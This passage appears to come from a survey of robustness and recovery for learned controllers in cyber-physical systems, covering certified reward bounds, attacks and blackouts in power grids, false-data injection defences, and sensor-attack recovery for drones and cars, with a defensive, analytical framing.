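| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 |

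More noise would extend the guarantee to larger attacks but make the lander fly worse. The full method solves an optimisation problem to get a tighter limit and can give extra weight to bad outcomes. It estimates the limit from simulated runs, with 99% confidence.

The experiments covered Lunar Lander, balancing a pole on a cart, and deciding when to repair a machine that wears out. Policies trained to be somewhat averse to risk usually had higher guaranteed rewards, while extreme aversion lowered them again. In the repair task, moderate caution helps because the policy repairs the machine earlier, so a misreading of its condition is less likely to change the decision. But repairing far too early wastes money whether or not there is an attack.

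Li, Panda and Xiang consider a narrow set of attacks. They assume that the attacker alters only the first observation, reasoning that the effects carry through the rest of the run. The attack budget also applies to the whole run. Even if the attacker could spread it out, a bias of 0.05 on a single reading for 400 steps would use up an l2 budget of 1, the largest they examined for Lunar Lander. The slow sensor attacks of the previous section, whose bias grew until the plant failed, would quickly exceed such a budget.

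Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, allow a change of up to ε in every observation. They prove that the total reward lost is at most

2[1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × R_max × c × L × ε

Here R_max is the largest reward or penalty in one step, γ is the discount as before, and c depends on the type of policy. L is an upper bound on how strongly the network's output responds to its input, found by multiplying together the sizes of its layers' weights.

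The bound is general but can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the factor in front of R_max is about 19,800. The total discounted reward always lies between −100 and +100 times R_max, so the bound is uninformative unless c × L × ε is below about 0.01. For a policy that chooses among a few fixed options, c is 1/4. With ε = 0.05, L would have to be below 0.8, but three layers of size 5 give L = 125. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose in practice and also derive a sharper one that depends on which states occur.

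Their main theorem is that pruning, which sets some of the network's weights to zero, cannot increase this bound. In tests on three simulated robots, including Walker2d and HalfCheetah, moderate pruning improved certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the normal reward. The title is stronger than the theorem, because a smaller upper bound on the damage does not mean less damage. For example, a tiny network might compute 3x − 3.2x, which is −0.2x. Pruning the first term lowers L from 6.2 to 4.5, but the output becomes −3.2x and responds 16 times as strongly to a false reading.

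### Certified reward and certified safety

Even a tight guarantee of average reward allows some disasters. If a crash never scores more than R_crash and no episode scores more than R_top, a guaranteed average of R allows a crash probability p of up to

p = (R_top − R) / (R_top − R_crash)

In the lunar-lander experiment, R_top is 3 and R_crash is 1. Even if someone proved that the robust agent's average of 2.39 held under every attack within the budget, 30% of landings could still end in a crash. Limiting crashes to one in a million landings would require a guaranteed average within 0.000002 of a perfect score. This calculation also assumes that the reward always ranks a crash below a landing, and the drone task in Fan and colleagues' tests shows that this assumption is unreliable.

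Certified safety means a proof that the state never leaves the safe set under any attack in the stated set. For the example plant, a learned policy can have one. Suppose engineers establish that its command is always within 0.1 of −0.7 times the reading, for every reading between −2.7 and 2.7. An attacker may falsify each reading by up to 0.2, at every step and for as long as they like, and the disturbance may push by up to 1. From any state within 2.48 of the target, the next deviation is at most

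0.5 × 2.48 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.48

so the state can never get further away than that. The proof does not mention rewards, averages or a particular method of attack. It needs one fact about the network, which engineers can check by evaluating it at closely spaced readings and limiting how much its output can change in between.

This check quickly becomes impractical, since ten values for each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings make 10¹⁷ combinations. Li, Panda and Xiang describe an earlier method that avoids the grid by passing whole ranges of inputs through the network layer by layer. But that method certifies the expected reward of each action, so it leaves the same gap between reward and safety. The engineers would also need an invariant set for the robot, which is hard to find even without a neural network.

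It may be better to filter the network's commands than to prove anything about the network itself. A learned policy could supply the intended command to the controller by Tan, Ong and colleagues, which replaces unsafe commands regardless of their source. Training would then affect the plant's performance but not its safety. This would satisfy the fourth premise for some linear plants with a known model, although the robustness would come from a controller that isn't learned.

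## Power grids

Power grids have used something like a safety filter for decades. Simple devices with fixed settings protect the lines and generators, while slower software and people manage everything else. Grids have also suffered real attacks and blackouts, some recorded to the second, and these records are useful for checking whether recovery comes too late.

### How fast each layer acts

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand at every moment. If demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 Hz. The voltage at each point also has to stay within limits. Several layers of control regulate frequency and voltage. The times below are typical values, except those for primary frequency control, which are European requirements.

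| Layer | What it does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Opens a circuit breaker when it measures a dangerous current or voltage | Tens of milliseconds |
| Generator's voltage regulator | Adjusts the generator's magnetic field to hold the voltage | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Primary frequency control | Changes generator output when the frequency moves | Starts within 2 seconds, full effect within 30 |
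| Automatic generation control | Sends generators new targets from a central computer | Seconds to minutes |
| Operators | Switch equipment and change schedules | Minutes |
| Restoration | Restarts the grid after a blackout | Hours |

A recovery scheme that takes a second or two is too slow for the first two layers. One panellist in the roundtable *Role of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagchi, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a synchronous generator can need a response within a few milliseconds. The central computer can recover more slowly. If it crashes for ten seconds, the generators keep their last targets and primary control continues to hold the frequency, so there is time to restart it or switch to a backup.

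Even primary control can be too slow after a large loss. Suppose a 50 Hz grid suddenly loses 10% of its generation. The frequency at first falls at

50 × 0.1 / (2H) hertz per second

where H is how many seconds the spinning machines could supply full power from their stored energy. If H is 4, the frequency falls by 0.625 Hz per second. It is down by 1 Hz after 1.6 seconds, before European rules require primary control to have started.

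### The N-1 rule and load shedding

To prepare for sudden losses, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. Suppose three lines connect two cities and each can carry 100 MW. The operator may send only 200 MW in total, so that if one line fails, the other two can carry everything. A third of the lines' capacity therefore stays unused on ordinary days. The N-1 rule is a form of robust control in which the disturbance set W contains every loss of one element.

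The rule does not cover two losses at once. If an attacker opens two of the lines, the third has to carry 200 MW, its relay disconnects it, and the second city loses its supply. The same can happen if a second line fails before the operator has reduced the flow after the first failure.

Automatic load shedding is the next line of defence. When the frequency falls past preset thresholds, relays disconnect preselected blocks of customers until demand matches the remaining generation. The relays react while the grid is running, but they need no diagnosis, because a shortage of power lowers the frequency whether a storm or an intruder caused it. Restoring supply after a blackout belongs to resilience, since someone has to find out what still works and restart it in a safe order.

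### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025, in a blackout that shows how fast failures can cascade through a grid. The board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, said nothing in the findings indicated an attack (Insurance Journal, 2025). ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) is the source for the times.

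| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The sequence took 24 seconds, and the last four events took five seconds. Generators had been helping hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields. When the voltage rose too high, their protection systems disconnected them. This raised the voltage further, and more generators disconnected.

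Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which also absorb reactive power. But staff in Spain switch these manually, and at 12:32, with about 58% of the reactors' capacity connected, they had no time to connect the rest. Operators had disconnected reactors earlier in the day because the voltage was low during grid oscillations. Their measures against the oscillations worked but also raised the voltage. Each action made sense for the problem it addressed, but together they used up some of the margin for further voltage increases.

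Load shedding started automatically in both countries but could not stop the blackout, because it corrects a shortage of power and this cascade began with excess voltage. Disconnecting customers may have worsened the excess, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage.

This supports the premise that correction, at least by people, can come too late. But the fixed defences also failed, because their designers had not prepared for this effect. ENTSO-E recommends changes such as faster automatic voltage control by generators, and considers these changes already technically feasible.

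Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The grid had passed the point where that afternoon's supply could be saved, but most of its equipment was ready to run again. Whether a blackout counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on how the safe set is defined. A grid operator can restore power within a day, but a patient who depends on powered equipment may not survive that long.

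### The attacks on Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* relies on interviews with staff, because the US investigators could not review the technical evidence themselves. The attackers logged in remotely, probably with stolen passwords, and operated the breakers. They struck the three companies within 30 minutes of each other. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), one company lost 30 substations for three hours, far more than the loss of a single component that the N-1 rule covers.

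The attackers also tried to obstruct the recovery. They erased files on control computers, corrupted the firmware of communication devices at substations, and scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to switch off.

Field crews restored the power by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that this took three to six hours, and that utilities more reliant on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. It helped that the breakers still worked and that people knew how to run the grid without its computers. A utility that hands more of its operation to learned controllers could lose that knowledge unless it keeps training people for manual work.

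In December 2016, malware known as CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer caused a blackout at a Kyiv substation. *Anatomy of an attack* describes it as the first malware to disrupt a grid largely by itself, without people operating the breakers remotely. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, puts the loss at about 200 MW for one hour.

The security company Dragos found that the malware also tried to disable protective relays, but this more worrying part of the attack failed. Dragos argues that the blackout was only meant to prepare for it. Restoring power quickly had worked well in 2015, but if operators had done so with the relays off, a fault could have caused lasting damage to equipment before anything disconnected it.

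Ukraine's grid later held up well under bombardment. At the 2023 roundtable, Bagchi called it surprisingly good at preventing large-scale blackouts and supposed that lessons from the 2015 attack had helped. That explanation is doubtful, because protection against stolen passwords does little against missiles. Millions of people still lost heating and power in freezing temperatures in the winter of 2025–26, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026). On 3 November 2026, strikes damaged energy facilities in ten regions. Restoring a destroyed power station takes much longer than closing a breaker, which crews can do in hours.

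### Attacks on energy sites in 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team, they used default passwords on many of the devices. At most of the farms, they loaded corrupted firmware onto the controllers that connect the site to the grid operator, making them reboot endlessly. The operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. In two cases, the attackers also disabled protection relays.

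CERT Polska judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The grid's spare capacity protected it, with no need to detect or repair anything first. The loss of contact was still serious, because an operator who cannot see or control a site has fewer ways to respond to the next disturbance.

The attackers also targeted a large heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. They tried to erase data throughout its network, but security software blocked them. Suspicious activity there had begun in March, nine months earlier, though CERT Polska could not establish whether the same group was responsible throughout. This timeline complicates the argument about late recovery, because the destructive phase of an attack on a grid may last minutes but the preparation can take months. A defender who finds the intruder during the preparation does not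 have to respond within seconds.

The attackers shut down the steam turbine and water treatment at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people, as CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed eight months later. Operators responded quickly enough to keep the heat on. The attackers had entered through a private mobile network that let any device communicate with any other, a configuration that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland. Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, blame a different Russian state group from the one CERT Polska named (The Hacker News, 2026).

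In July 2026 a small British power plant went offline for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) cites a minister's confirmation that a cyber incident had affected a small generator, although the link to Iran is only suspected. The plant was slow to recover, but its loss had no noticeable effect on the national supply.

Attackers have begun to use AI to prepare attacks on industrial control systems. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and partner agencies warned of AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, that target Siemens industrial controllers, including those used in energy generation and distribution. The agencies describe reconnaissance and the development of attack tools, the slow phase of an attack that defenders have the best chance of interrupting.

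### A generator with two modes

After an attack opens circuit breakers, the generators still running must operate on a damaged grid until crews repair it. Zhu and Başar designed a voltage regulator for this situation in *Robust and Resilient Control Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2011). Their generator has a normal mode and a post-attack mode, which applies, for instance, after an intruder has damaged circuit breakers. The state x consists of the generator's angle relative to the grid, its relative speed and its electrical power.

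Within each mode i, the regulator is an H-infinity controller with the command

u = −Rᵢ⁻¹Bᵢ′Zᵢx

where Bᵢ describes how commands affect the generator and Rᵢ sets the cost of using them. The matrix Zᵢ comes from the equation

Aᵢ′Zᵢ + ZᵢAᵢ − Zᵢ(BᵢRᵢ⁻¹Bᵢ′ − DᵢDᵢ′/γ²)Zᵢ + Qᵢ + Σⱼ λᵢⱼZⱼ = 0

Aᵢ describes the generator's own motion, Dᵢ describes how disturbances enter, Qᵢ sets the penalty for deviations, and γ is the permitted amplification. The last term contains λᵢⱼ, the rate of switching from mode i to mode j. It makes the controller in normal operation depend on how likely the post-attack mode is and how large the penalty would be in that mode. Without this term, this would be ordinary robust control for a single mode.

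The switching rates depend on a second game, between an attacker and a defender. The table shows the rate of switching to the post-attack mode for each pair of choices, and the long-run cost, calculated from Zhu and Başar's figures, if both sides stick to those choices.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | Rate 0.1, cost about 13,100 | Rate 0.05, cost about 9,500 |
| Undefended | Rate 0.95, cost about 43,500 | Rate 0.05, cost about 9,500 |

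Zhu and Başar conclude that the defender should always defend and the attacker should never attack. They are right about the defender but seem to be mistaken about the attacker. The cost they report for the solution, 13,087, is the cost when the attacker does attack. Their model assigns no cost to attacking, and an attack raises the defender's cost, so the attacker does better by attacking.

In a simulation, the grid switches to the post-attack mode at time 10, and the regulator brings the generator's speed back under control. The example doesn't include repair, so the generator never returns to normal mode, and resilience here means running steadily in a damaged grid.

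The design assumes that the regulator always knows the mode and the full state, so it leaves out detection and diagnosis. It also assumes that the generator settles after each switch before the next one happens. Zhu and Başar defend this second assumption on the grounds that cyber events usually take days and physical dynamics take seconds. But in the Iberian cascade, major disconnections occurred a second apart, and an attacker who controls many breakers could open them just as quickly.

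### Learned voltage control under attack

The attackers in Ukraine and Poland targeted ordinary equipment such as breakers, relays and remote terminals. Learned controllers would be a newer target, and there is little public evidence that any directly control a live grid. Most of the models in CISA's guidance only give operators information or advice. Zhao and colleagues propose a future design in which learning agents throughout the grid would detect and respond to attacks.

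The best evidence therefore comes from simulations. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) trains a neural network to control the voltage on a standard test network with 123 buses (connection points). Once an hour, the controller chooses settings for solar inverters, capacitor banks, transformer taps and batteries. It earns more reward for keeping voltages close to normal, wasting little power and not switching equipment too often.

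The attacker knows the network completely and can change each voltage reading by up to 0.1, on a scale where the normal voltage is 1. The permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05, so a normal voltage can look seriously too high or too low. Chung and Zhang used two methods to find harmful changes. FGSM, the simpler method, takes a single large step in the direction that looks most harmful, while PGD, the stronger one, takes 20 small steps and recalculates the direction each time.

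They then trained two more controllers, one against each method. After the first 1,000 training episodes, about half of the episodes included attacks. The table shows results over 50 simulated days.

| Training | Test | Average reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No attack | −7.11 | 650 |
| Ordinary | FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Against FGSM | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 |
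| Against FGSM | PGD | −10.35 | 257 |
| Against PGD | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 |
| Against PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 |

Adversarial training helped a lot. It also helped against an attack not used in training, but only partly when that attack was stronger than the one used. The controller trained against the stronger attack had no violations under the weaker one, while the controller trained against the weaker attack had 257 under the stronger one. An attack stronger than PGD might still cause violations.

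FGSM reduced the ordinary controller's reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused almost twice as many violations, which again shows that reward is a poor measure of safety.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Even without an attack, the ordinary controller had 650 violations and earned less reward than both adversarially trained controllers (−6.88 and −6.73). Chung and Zhang suggest that attacks during training made the controllers explore more. If so, some of the benefit came from better training in general, and the improvement might have been smaller against a better ordinary controller.

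The study also does not test whether recovery would come too late. Its simulation recalculates voltages once an hour and does not model cascading failures like the Iberian one, so a controller that makes a bad choice can correct it an hour later.

### False data in the grid's state estimate

Control centres combine voltage and power readings into a state estimate and check whether the readings agree with each other. In the simplest version, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state of the grid, H describes how the state determines each reading, and e is noise. The check uses the residual z − Hx̂, where x̂ is the estimate.

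An attacker who knows H can get past this check by adding Hc to the readings, for any false shift c. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before. For example, suppose 100 MW flows into a substation and leaves on two lines carrying 60 and 40 MW. If an attacker changes only the first line's reading to 70, the numbers no longer add up. If the attacker also changes the second to 30, they do, and the operator has the wrong picture of both lines.

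*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the sensors' labels to try to disrupt such attacks. The attacker's +10 and −10 then often land on the wrong sensors, and the readings are no longer consistent with one another. The control centre restores the right order either by using a secret number, the seed, shared with the shuffling device, or by predicting the readings with a learned model and matching them to those that arrive. A learned agent decides how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how to restore their order.

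Haider and colleagues first tested the agent against a fixed set of attacks, then trained an attacker that could observe how much the agent was shuffling and adapt to it. In the table, a stealthy attack is one that reaches its intended sensor and escapes detection. The estimation error is the relative error at the attacked sensors.

| Test grid | Stealthy, fixed attacks | Stealthy, adaptive attacker | Error, fixed attacks | Error, adaptive attacker |
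|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2% | 2.6% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 57 buses | 2.9% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118 buses | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

The defence detected attacks well, and on the two larger grids the adaptive attacker was worse at evading detection than the fixed attacks. But the estimation error rose sharply on every grid. Haider and colleagues report an increase of up to 2.6 times, although their figures for the 118-bus grid imply about four times. The adaptive attacker's reward for damaging the estimate exceeded its penalty for being detected, so it had little incentive to avoid detection. An alarm alerts the operator, but the central computer must still calculate the generators' targets within seconds, using a less accurate estimate.

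The seed is another weak point. On the 14-bus grid, 31% of attacks were stealthy without any shuffling. When an attacker had stolen the seed and the system shuffled only 20% of the sensors, the share rose to 46%, because the failed unscrambling moved some of the false data back to the sensors the attacker wanted. Restoring some sensors by prediction limits the damage, but Haider and colleagues have not measured how well shuffling and prediction work together after the seed is stolen.

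The defence also ran on a test bench with one physical sensor, 18 simulated ones and real communication links. By the end of the session it was detecting 83% of the false data. It reshuffled every three seconds, and the new order took effect after 78 milliseconds on average and 383 at worst. That is fast enough for automatic generation control but far too slow for a relay.

The defence also relies on the attacker being unable to work out the new order quickly, and Haider and colleagues exclude attackers who can do so before the sensors next send data, 17 to 33 milliseconds later. The control centre's own matching takes 17 to 92 milliseconds, even though it has fewer sensors to match than an attacker would. The exclusion therefore seems reasonable for now, but these times are close enough that a faster matching method could make it unrealistic.

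## Road vehicles and drones

A vehicle may be less than a second from a collision when an attack begins, and restoring control after a collision cannot undo the damage. In the Iberian blackout, by contrast, most of the grid's equipment was ready to run again soon afterwards.

If a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) takes one second to recover, it covers 30 m under false control. On a straight, empty road that might do no harm, so sideways movement is usually the more urgent problem. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side. If an attacker turns the steering enough to accelerate the car sideways at 3 m/s², it crosses the lane marking after 0.75 seconds. When control returns after one second, the car is 1.5 m off centre and still moving sideways at 3 m/s. Steering back equally hard to stop that movement takes another second and another 1.5 m, by which time the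 whole car is in the next lane.

The car moves sideways by a total of 3T² metres, where T is the recovery time in seconds. To stay in its lane, it therefore has to recover within about 0.53 seconds. Limiting sideways acceleration to 0.85 m/s² would allow a full second, but at this speed the car could then no longer follow a flat curve with a radius below about 1,060 m.

A car can stop in most situations, and once stopped it needs no controller. A drone has to keep producing thrust. If its motors stop at a height of 10 m, it hits the ground 1.4 seconds later. A drone with several rotors can hover while its software recovers, but hovering requires fast, correct control. An aeroplane can't hover, so it has to recover while flying forwards.

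### Attacks shown on real hardware

The table gives the most realistic setting in which people have publicly demonstrated each type of attack.

| Attack | Effect | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | The vehicle computes the wrong position | At sea, on a yacht |
| Sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency | The drone misjudges its rotation | Researchers' tests on real drones |
| Electromagnetic interference | The flight controller loses contact with its motion sensors | Researchers' tests on real flight-control boards |
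| Magnetic field beside a wheel | The brakes receive a false wheel speed | Laboratory bench, with real sensors |
| Laser or projected image | A lidar or camera detects false objects or motion | Researchers' tests on real sensors |
| Messages on a car's internal network | The car brakes, steers or loses power | Public road |

Attacks on satellite navigation are the least confined to the laboratory. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that hobbyist radio equipment is enough to study them. Iran claims it used a cyberattack to land an American surveillance drone on its territory in 2011.

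The wheel-speed attack is the least developed. In 2013, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, used a small electromagnet to feed false speeds to industrial anti-lock braking sensors, but did not do so in a moving car. A false speed could make the anti-lock system release a brake that the car needs. It could also make stability control, which uses the same sensors, brake a single wheel unnecessarily.

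In 2015, two researchers remotely cut the power of a Jeep on an American highway, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software. The researchers did not need to deceive a sensor because, as Bulusu notes, an attacker who reaches a car's internal network can send steering and braking commands directly.

### Drones that lose their motion sensors

A drone's motion sensors measure its rotation and acceleration, and it cannot stay level for long without them. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *MARS* that attacks on these sensors crash drones within seconds. Spare sensors of the same type don't help, because the sound or interference used in an attack disrupts all of them. GPS is too slow to replace the motion sensors, since it typically updates 5 to 10 times a second and they update about 100 times.

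Meng and colleagues measure how fast each rotor turns, using cheap optical or magnetic counters that these attacks do not affect. A physical model converts the rotor speeds into thrust and torque, from which the drone estimates its tilt. The estimate is most accurate near hovering, so after an alarm the drone brakes and hovers before resuming its mission. They demonstrated this on real drones and in simulation, but an aeroplane could not use the same sequence because it cannot hover.

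Even a fast alarm may come after the damage has begun. In *VIMU*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn that some attacks can crash a drone within one sampling interval. They presumably mean loss of control, since falling even 1 m takes almost half a second. Their system holds new sensor data in a short queue and checks it before it can affect the state estimate, much as BFT++ delays inputs to its backup controller. In the meantime, a physical model predicts the drone's motion. The queue lets the system detect an attack before it does harm, but makes it rely on slightly older data.

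### SpecGuard

*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) is the strongest case for learned recovery among these systems, mainly because its designers tested it so widely. They wanted drones and small ground rovers to obey their mission's rules while recovering from an attack. These include rules on altitude, distance from obstacles and geofences (virtual boundaries). Earlier methods mostly aimed to prevent an immediate crash. After an attack on a drone's gyroscope, one such method kept the drone in the air, but at 15 m when the mission required at least 25 m.

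SpecGuard reconstructs the vehicle's state by running a model forward from recent states that an attack detector has classified as clean. It then replaces only the readings of the sensor that a separate diagnosis module has identified as attacked. In tests, the mean squared error in position was 3.25, compared with 18.91 for the autopilot's usual way of combining sensor readings.

A neural network, the recovery policy, then takes over from the ordinary controller. SpecGuard therefore combines shallow and deep recovery. Dash and colleagues trained the policy in two phases. In the first, there were no attacks, and the policy earned a reward for how well it obeyed each rule. If the rule is to stay more than 5 m from obstacles, the reward is 1 beyond that distance. Closer in, it is

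2 / (1 + e^(−k(d − 5))) − 1

where d is the distance in metres and k sets how steeply the reward falls. With k = 1, the reward is −0.46 at 4 m and −0.91 at 2 m, so the policy can learn that 2 m is worse. When a simpler reward recorded only whether the vehicle had obeyed each rule, about 25% of missions' rule checks still ended in violations without any attack. The graded reward eliminated them.

In the second phase, the policy trained against a learned attacker that chose which sensor to falsify, by how much and for how long. This is adversarial training, which Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues recommend as an alternative to resilience. Reconstruction makes the training practical by reducing the error in false GPS data, which can be up to 50 m, to a small error that the policy has to cope with.

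Dash and colleagues ran more than 18,000 simulated missions, each lasting one to five minutes, in ten settings that included suburbs, city streets and a factory. They attacked one of six sensor types at a time. They counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle finished within 5 m of its destination. The violation rate is the share of the attacker's intended rule violations that happened.

| Version | Violation rate | Successful recoveries |
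|---|---|---|
| Complete SpecGuard | 13.5% | 92.1% |
| Without the recovery policy | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| Without state reconstruction | 67.9% | About half the complete version's rate |
| Best earlier methods | About 66% | About 46% |

The complete version of SpecGuard had no collisions, even when it missed its destination. The two best earlier methods collided in 81% of their failures, or roughly 44% of all missions. SpecGuard still recovered 90.4% of the time against attacks that built up gradually.

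A learned controller can evidently recover well, contrary to the third premise of Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues' argument. But the third row of the table gives that premise some support, because without reconstruction the policy faces much larger errors, and adversarial training alone does not prepare it for them.

Dash and colleagues also compared a version of the policy that takes over only after an alarm with one that controls the vehicle all the time. The alarm-triggered version had slightly fewer violations, learned four times as fast and brought vehicles back to safety three times as fast. However, the test does not cleanly compare resilience with robustness, because both versions depend on the detector for state reconstruction.

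The evidence is weakest on timing. Dash and colleagues measured recovery time only from the moment of detection, so their results leave out the first part of the time budget, the delay before detection. They did not measure how often the detector failed. The vehicles also had more time than the car in the lane example. In one test without protection, a real rover hit an obstacle five seconds after the attack began.

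Dash and colleagues ran 20 missions each on a real drone and a real rover, injecting the false data through software instead of using sound or radio signals. The drone succeeded in 90% of its missions and the rover in 100%, and neither crashed. With only 20 flights, the drone's true crash rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. In simulation, attacking GPS and the gyroscope together raised the violation rate to 24%.

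### Newer learned defences

Newer systems go further than SpecGuard in some respects, although their designers did not test them against it. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains a drone controller that needs no alarm. A "teacher" network is given the sensor that a simulated attacker has falsified and the size of the error, and learns to produce a compact description of the drone's state. The controller learns to fly from this description. A "student" network then learns to produce the same description from recent sensor data alone, and replaces the teacher in flight.

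Unlike the lunar-lander experiment, the ARMOR tests compared adversarial training with a controller that has a recovery mode. The recovery design uses a learned policy in unsafe zones and a conventional controller elsewhere. The table gives the share of missions that succeeded, then the share that ended in a crash.

| Controller | Attack on one of five sensors | Gradual attack on GPS | Trained on GPS attacks, tested on gyroscope attacks |
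|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery design | 42%, 41% | 59%, 22% | Not tested |
| Adversarial training | 83%, 0% | 63%, 18% | 0%, 60% |
| ARMOR | 88%, 0% | 81%, 0% | 60%, 0% |

Adversarial training did much better than the recovery design against familiar attacks, which supports the preference for robustness. But it failed completely when the attack targeted a different sensor. ARMOR did better after this change, though four in ten missions still failed. These results all come from one simulated drone, and a stronger recovery design such as SpecGuard might have narrowed the gap.

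ARMOR protects the controller's inputs, so it does little about an attacker who alters the commands. Muneeba Asif makes a similar point in *SHIELD*, a heise online article about a recovery system that also covers a drone's control and drive systems. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) put a small neural network between the controller and the motors. At every step, this monitor receives the possibly altered command and tries to restore the original. They criticise Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues' approach because it hardens the controller in advance but sends altered commands straight to the actuators.

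In simulation, ASGARD completed 95% of missions without a crash when the attacker altered one of four commands. ARMOR, retrained for such attacks, completed about 50%. When the attacker altered all four, ASGARD completed 67% and crashed in 10%, while ARMOR always crashed. The tests did not include a controller trained with the method of Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, so they don't show whether correcting altered commands works better than training a controller to withstand them.

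ASGARD's protection also depends on which part of the system the attacker targets. The monitor is in read-only memory, but commands have to be in writable memory, so an attacker who changed the monitor's output would bypass the correction. Salehi and Pattabiraman claim only that the monitor shortens the time available for tampering.

*Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) trains neural networks as backups for sections of a vehicle's conventional control software. Each network imitates one section and replaces it when an existing detector finds that an attacker has taken over that section. The network accepts only a fixed set of numbers, so an exploit that relies on an oversized input is unlikely to work on it.

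Halting the software in response to an attack can itself crash a moving vehicle, so Chameleon uses replacement instead. In tests on four simulated and three real vehicles, it recovered all five types of mission under attack. The vehicles ended on average 7.8 m from their destination, compared with 48.2 m for a method that substitutes default values. A mission counts as a success if it ends within 10 m of the destination, which is twice the margin used for SpecGuard.

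Drones that fly together can help one another recover their positions. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies false satellite signals that shift a whole swarm together, so that the drones' positions still agree with each other. If some drones have an independent position reference, the others can work out their positions from measured distances. In simulation, this kept errors to about half a metre for drones with and without the reference. The error was 0.31 m when a quarter of the participants sent false data and 2.27 m when half did. This fits Fawzi and colleagues' result that no system can tolerate false data from half its sensors.

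### Stopping in a safe place

The usual fallback in automated driving is a minimal risk condition, a stop where a crash is unlikely, such as on the hard shoulder. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to first prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts to stop no sooner than 10 seconds later, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 m in those 10 seconds and another 113 m in 7.5 seconds of braking at that limit.

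The car therefore needs working sensors, steering and brakes for 17.5 seconds. The regulation allows it to begin stopping at once after a severe failure, but it still needs them for 7.5 seconds. This kind of fallback works much better when a camera fails and a spare is working than when an attacker controls the steering.

Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in a fast lane, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. Moving to a better place to stop can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Nobody had attacked the taxi, but its software had misjudged the collision and chose a fallback that was wrong for the situation.

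An attacker can also make a car stop, for instance by making its lidar detect an obstacle that isn't there. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tests safeguards that need no attack detector. The car brakes hard only if an obstacle persists for a short time, limits abrupt changes in braking, and slows down when its perception becomes unstable. If the obstacle is real, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 9 m closer to it during a 0.3-second delay. Slowing down early seems the better safeguard, because it leaves more room whether the obstacle is real or not.

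For a drone, the equivalent of pulling over is landing, but it may land on people or where the attacker can seize it. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model choose a landing site from the drone's camera images, for example an empty roof instead of a crowded one, so that the drone need not rely on safe destinations chosen in advance. A conventional controller would fly the drone.

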